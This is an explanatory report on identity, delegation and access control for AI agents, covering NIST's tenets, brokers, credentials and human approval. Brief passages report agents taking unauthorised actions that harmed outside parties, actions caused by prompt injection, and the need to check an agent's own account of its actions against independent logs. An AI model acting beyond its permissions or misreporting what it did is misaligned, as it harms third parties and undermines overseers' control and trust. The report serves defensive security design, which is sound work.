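An agent that sorts every customer's tickets works for the company as a whole. It runs as itself, and it may read the queue but change only the labels and the routing. An agent that changes a company's servers is usually working for one engineer, so each request carries her identity as well as its own, and it may do only what both of them are allowed to do:

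```
permitted = agent's permissions ∩ person's permissions
```

Suppose the bug-fixing agent may change the billing and support repositories, and the developer may change the billing repository and 40 others, but not support. The agent can then change only billing. This is much safer than using the developer's login, which would let the agent change all 41 of her repositories.

The resulting permissions can still be wider than the task requires, because the bug in ticket 311 concerns only one folder. In a comment to NIST, the digital identity company SpruceID (2026) proposes separating an agent's identity, which stays the same so that auditors can follow the agent over time, from its "capabilities", which last for one task or session. Booth and colleagues had asked the public whether an agent's identity should be permanent or change with the task, and under SpruceID's scheme only the permissions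 change.

### How much the agreement proves

The five groups in the table drew on common sources, so they did not reach the same conclusions independently. Dantuluri and Sundi take least privilege and complete mediation from Saltzer and Schroeder. Their broker and CB4A both use SPIFFE-style identities, and respondents to NIST's concept paper also recommended SPIFFE, according to Biometric Update. Those responses then shaped NIST's tenets. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) set out "agentic identity imperatives" in March, seven months before NIST published its list.

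The principles can be sound even though they share common origins. Least privilege has lasted fifty years because it limits the damage from many kinds of mistake. But a sixth list with the same items would add little evidence for them, especially if its writers had read the first five.

Several of the companies cited sell what they recommend. Entrust's design places a vault or key management system at the root of an agent's credentials, and Entrust sells key management. 1Password, which sells password and access management, urges readers to review NIST's work and is developing its own approach to agent identity with model makers and standards bodies. Companies that have thought hard about a problem often sell something to address it, so their commercial interest is a reason to ask for tests rather than to dismiss their advice.

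The principles are also broad enough that very different products can claim to meet them, so a buyer who asks only whether a product "supports least privilege" can't tell those products apart. Dantuluri and Sundi say that their company's commercial product, LLM Shield, meets the same eight requirements as their test broker. The broker issues a narrower token each time one agent delegates to another. Shield instead uses rules about which roles and agents may use which tools, and the customer's existing identity provider supplies fast revocation and automatic key replacement. These rules can keep an agent away from a tool, but it isn't clear that they narrow its authority at every delegation, as required.

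NIST's own publications aren't uniform either. In October, NIST and two other US agencies issued advice on responding to incidents in which agents act without authorisation during training or testing. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a commentary by the chief operating officer of the security vendor Mitiga, points out that the advice recommends monitoring the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, but leaves out the OAuth grants, API tokens and service principals through which a deployed agent acts. The advice also excludes actions caused by prompt injection from the incidents it covers.

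The advice is mainly for AI developers, so some difference in emphasis is reasonable. But in Mitiga's account, four large AI companies disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised action between July and October, and about half affected an outside party. An outside party can't monitor another company's model and can only examine its own login records and service logs, which the agent did not write. The commentary therefore recommends treating an agent's account of its actions as a claim and checking it against the log of the system that received the request.

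Testing is better evidence for a principle than its appearance on lists, and some principles have been tested more than others. Enforcement outside the model has been tested most, because researchers have attacked such checks on public benchmarks and measured how many attacks succeed. The case for giving agents a separate identity rests more on reasoning about logs. That reasoning is sound, but a separate identity helps mainly after something has gone wrong. Salesloft's Drift agent connected to Salesforce as its own approved application, but this did not stop thieves from using its tokens.

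### Extending the old standards or replacing them

Most people who answered NIST's concept paper wanted to extend existing identity standards, and NIST has taken the same approach. In an August post, NIST argued that these standards would prepare companies better than a return to old habits such as sharing passwords. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of the post, the standards include SPIFFE and OAuth for identity, DPoP against token theft, Rich Authorization Requests for narrow permissions and Transaction Tokens for chains of calls. NIST also mentions AuthZEN, a common interface through which a service can request a decision from a separate policy component.

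The main argument for this approach is that companies already run much of the software it needs and know how that software fails. Workload identity, token exchange and proof of possession all existed before today's agents, and a company can combine them without asking every supplier to adopt a new login system.

However, some of these "existing" standards are unfinished. Transaction Tokens and the Identity Assertion grant, which NIST also lists, were still drafts in the autumn of 2026. Dantuluri and Sundi also find a gap between the finished standards. No single standard describes how to issue each new agent in a delegation chain a token that is narrower than the previous one, tied to that agent, short-lived and checked outside the model. Separate standards cover most of these properties, but each company has to work out how to combine them, and companies may do so differently.

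The case for replacement is strongest where the parties have no prior relationship. The OpenID Foundation argues that many of the risks come from weak ways of deciding whom to trust, such as manually maintained lists of approved agents and unsigned descriptions of tools. Better tokens don't fix these weaknesses, because a service also has to verify which issuers are genuine, fetch their current keys and know what each is entitled to vouch for. The foundation wants a service to refuse a request when any of these checks fails, instead of silently falling back on old keys.

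The camp that proposes replacement would also build on existing standards. SpruceID, which considers credentials that carry their own permissions a serious alternative to OAuth delegation, would build them from verifiable credentials, decentralised identifiers and the format used for mobile driving licences. The choice is between standards designed for companies that already trust a common login system and standards designed for people who carry their own evidence. The first kind is the obvious place to start for the bug fixer, which works inside one company most of the time. A consumer's shopping agent has no employer to vouch for it, and @IT reports that NIST regards discussion of suitable methods for such agents as still at an early stage.

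### A central broker or portable credentials

A broker handles every request, so a company can change a rule or stop an agent in one place. Thakker thinks a proxy is the only way to keep a key from an agent when a service accepts only static API keys. But he warns of mistakes such as attaching a credential to any request the agent makes, or running the proxy on the agent's own machine. If a company's agents all share one credential behind the proxy, they also look identical in the service's log.

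The shared credential is easy to miss because each agent has its own identity at the proxy, so the company may seem to be following the principle. But the code host receives only the shared credential. If the bug fixer deletes a file, the host's log doesn't show which agent did it, and the investigator must match that log to the proxy's by time.

A portable credential, such as a verifiable credential, removes the need for the central component, but the company can no longer see each request and relies on the supplier to check whether the credential is still valid.

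Entrust uses both in one design. A vault issues short-lived credentials for particular sessions or actions, while verifiable credentials carry claims about the agent from one organisation to another. This seems a sensible division. The bug fixer, for example, could reach the company's own code host through a broker and present a portable credential to the ticket supplier. Which arrangement is cheaper or safer at large scale is still an open question. SpruceID has asked NIST to test it by comparing OAuth delegation with credential-based permissions on security, scalability and operating effort.

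### How often to involve a person

Nobody in this debate wants a person to approve everything, and few want agents to move money or delete data unsupervised. Practitioners don't agree, though, on exactly which actions need approval. NIST's tenets involve people "when the stakes rise", in Biometric Update's words, but a company still has to decide which stakes are high. None of Dantuluri and Sundi's eight requirements mentions human approval.

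In Infosecurity Magazine's opinion piece on agent identity, an agent may research, compare prices and draft, but a person must approve before it commits to spending, a delivery address or a change to login details. Thakker's infrastructure agent can propose a change and show its expected effects, but the change must pass the same review as a human engineer's before it is applied. This has a practical advantage over a new approval screen because the reviewers are already in place and expect to find mistakes.

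Another option is to approve a range of actions in advance. According to @IT, NIST's August post describes a "flight plan" that sets out what an agent may do, so software can stop the agent if it deviates. The developer would read one plan instead of twenty requests, but a plan written before the agent reads the ticket may omit something the bug fix needs.

The number of agents makes any rule harder to apply. Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the face-verification company iProov, told a conference that some people now have more than a hundred agents working for them. If a hundred agents each asked one question an hour, their user would get a question every 36 seconds all day, and even a conscientious person would stop reading the requests.

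Forrest also argues that a valid passkey or password can't show whether the human or the agent approved an action. Biometric Update reports that iProov has released open-source software called HAPS, the Human Approval and Presence Specification, which asks for evidence an agent can't supply, such as a live face. Forrest's concern is real if an agent can operate the software that holds the user's passkey, but weaker if the passkey is on a separate device that requires her fingerprint. A live face also shows only that the user was present, and she may not have checked the amount she was approving.

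Better evidence of approval matters partly because the law is unsettled. At the same conference, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that people's current protection against fraudulent purchases by agents comes from credit card rules. Long-standing law covers acting for someone else, but it was developed for human representatives, such as estate agents.

### What companies have adopted

There is much less evidence that companies follow these principles than that they support them. The best measurements concern MCP servers on the public internet. The study that found many of them offering tools without any authentication also tested 119 servers that did use OAuth. Dantuluri and Sundi report that every one of the 119 had at least one authentication flaw, so adopting the recommended standard did not ensure that operators set it up correctly. Servers inside companies may be better protected.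 Some public tools need no login, but the operators of these 119 servers had chosen to require one.

Popular agent frameworks don't enforce the principles by default either, as two separate examinations of LangGraph found. Suppliers can also make the principles harder to follow. The OpenID Foundation wants companies to treat API keys as deprecated, yet in March 2026 most language model providers still required one for direct access.

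An Infosecurity Magazine article argues that lack of awareness is no longer the obstacle to securing agents, and that companies can already register agents, enforce policy at a gateway, require approval for certain actions and protect their logs without any research breakthrough. This is mostly true within one company, but the article acknowledges that no agent identity protocol has been widely adopted across companies, so an agent's maker has to build a separate arrangement for each platform.

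Government agencies are at an early stage. The FedScoop commentary *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* notes that the US Social Security Administration recently asked industry for ideas on a strategy that includes agents. It argues that agencies have a head start because they have spent years reducing permanent access under "zero trust" programmes, which require systems to check every request, even one from inside the network. But those programmes were largely built around employees, so an agent that uses an employee's login can still pass the checks.

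### NIST's planned practice guide

NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and it wants the NCCoE project to close the gap. The project will draw on agents that organisations already use, build example systems for companies and consumers, and report shortcomings to the bodies that write the standards. It has begun with basic requirements, such as telling agents from people and establishing who delegated a task. According to FedScoop, the NCCoE outlined a demonstration in September in a DevSecOps setting, where teams build, secure and run software as a single process.

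The final product will be a practice guide in NIST's SP 1800 series, which gives companies worked examples to copy. It will contain architectures, build details and lessons from laboratory work with commercially available products. The guide could settle some practical questions that a list of principles can't, such as whether two vendors' systems pass on the same delegation record, or how long a revoked agent keeps working across several products. The guide would be most informative if NIST also published the combinations of products that failed.
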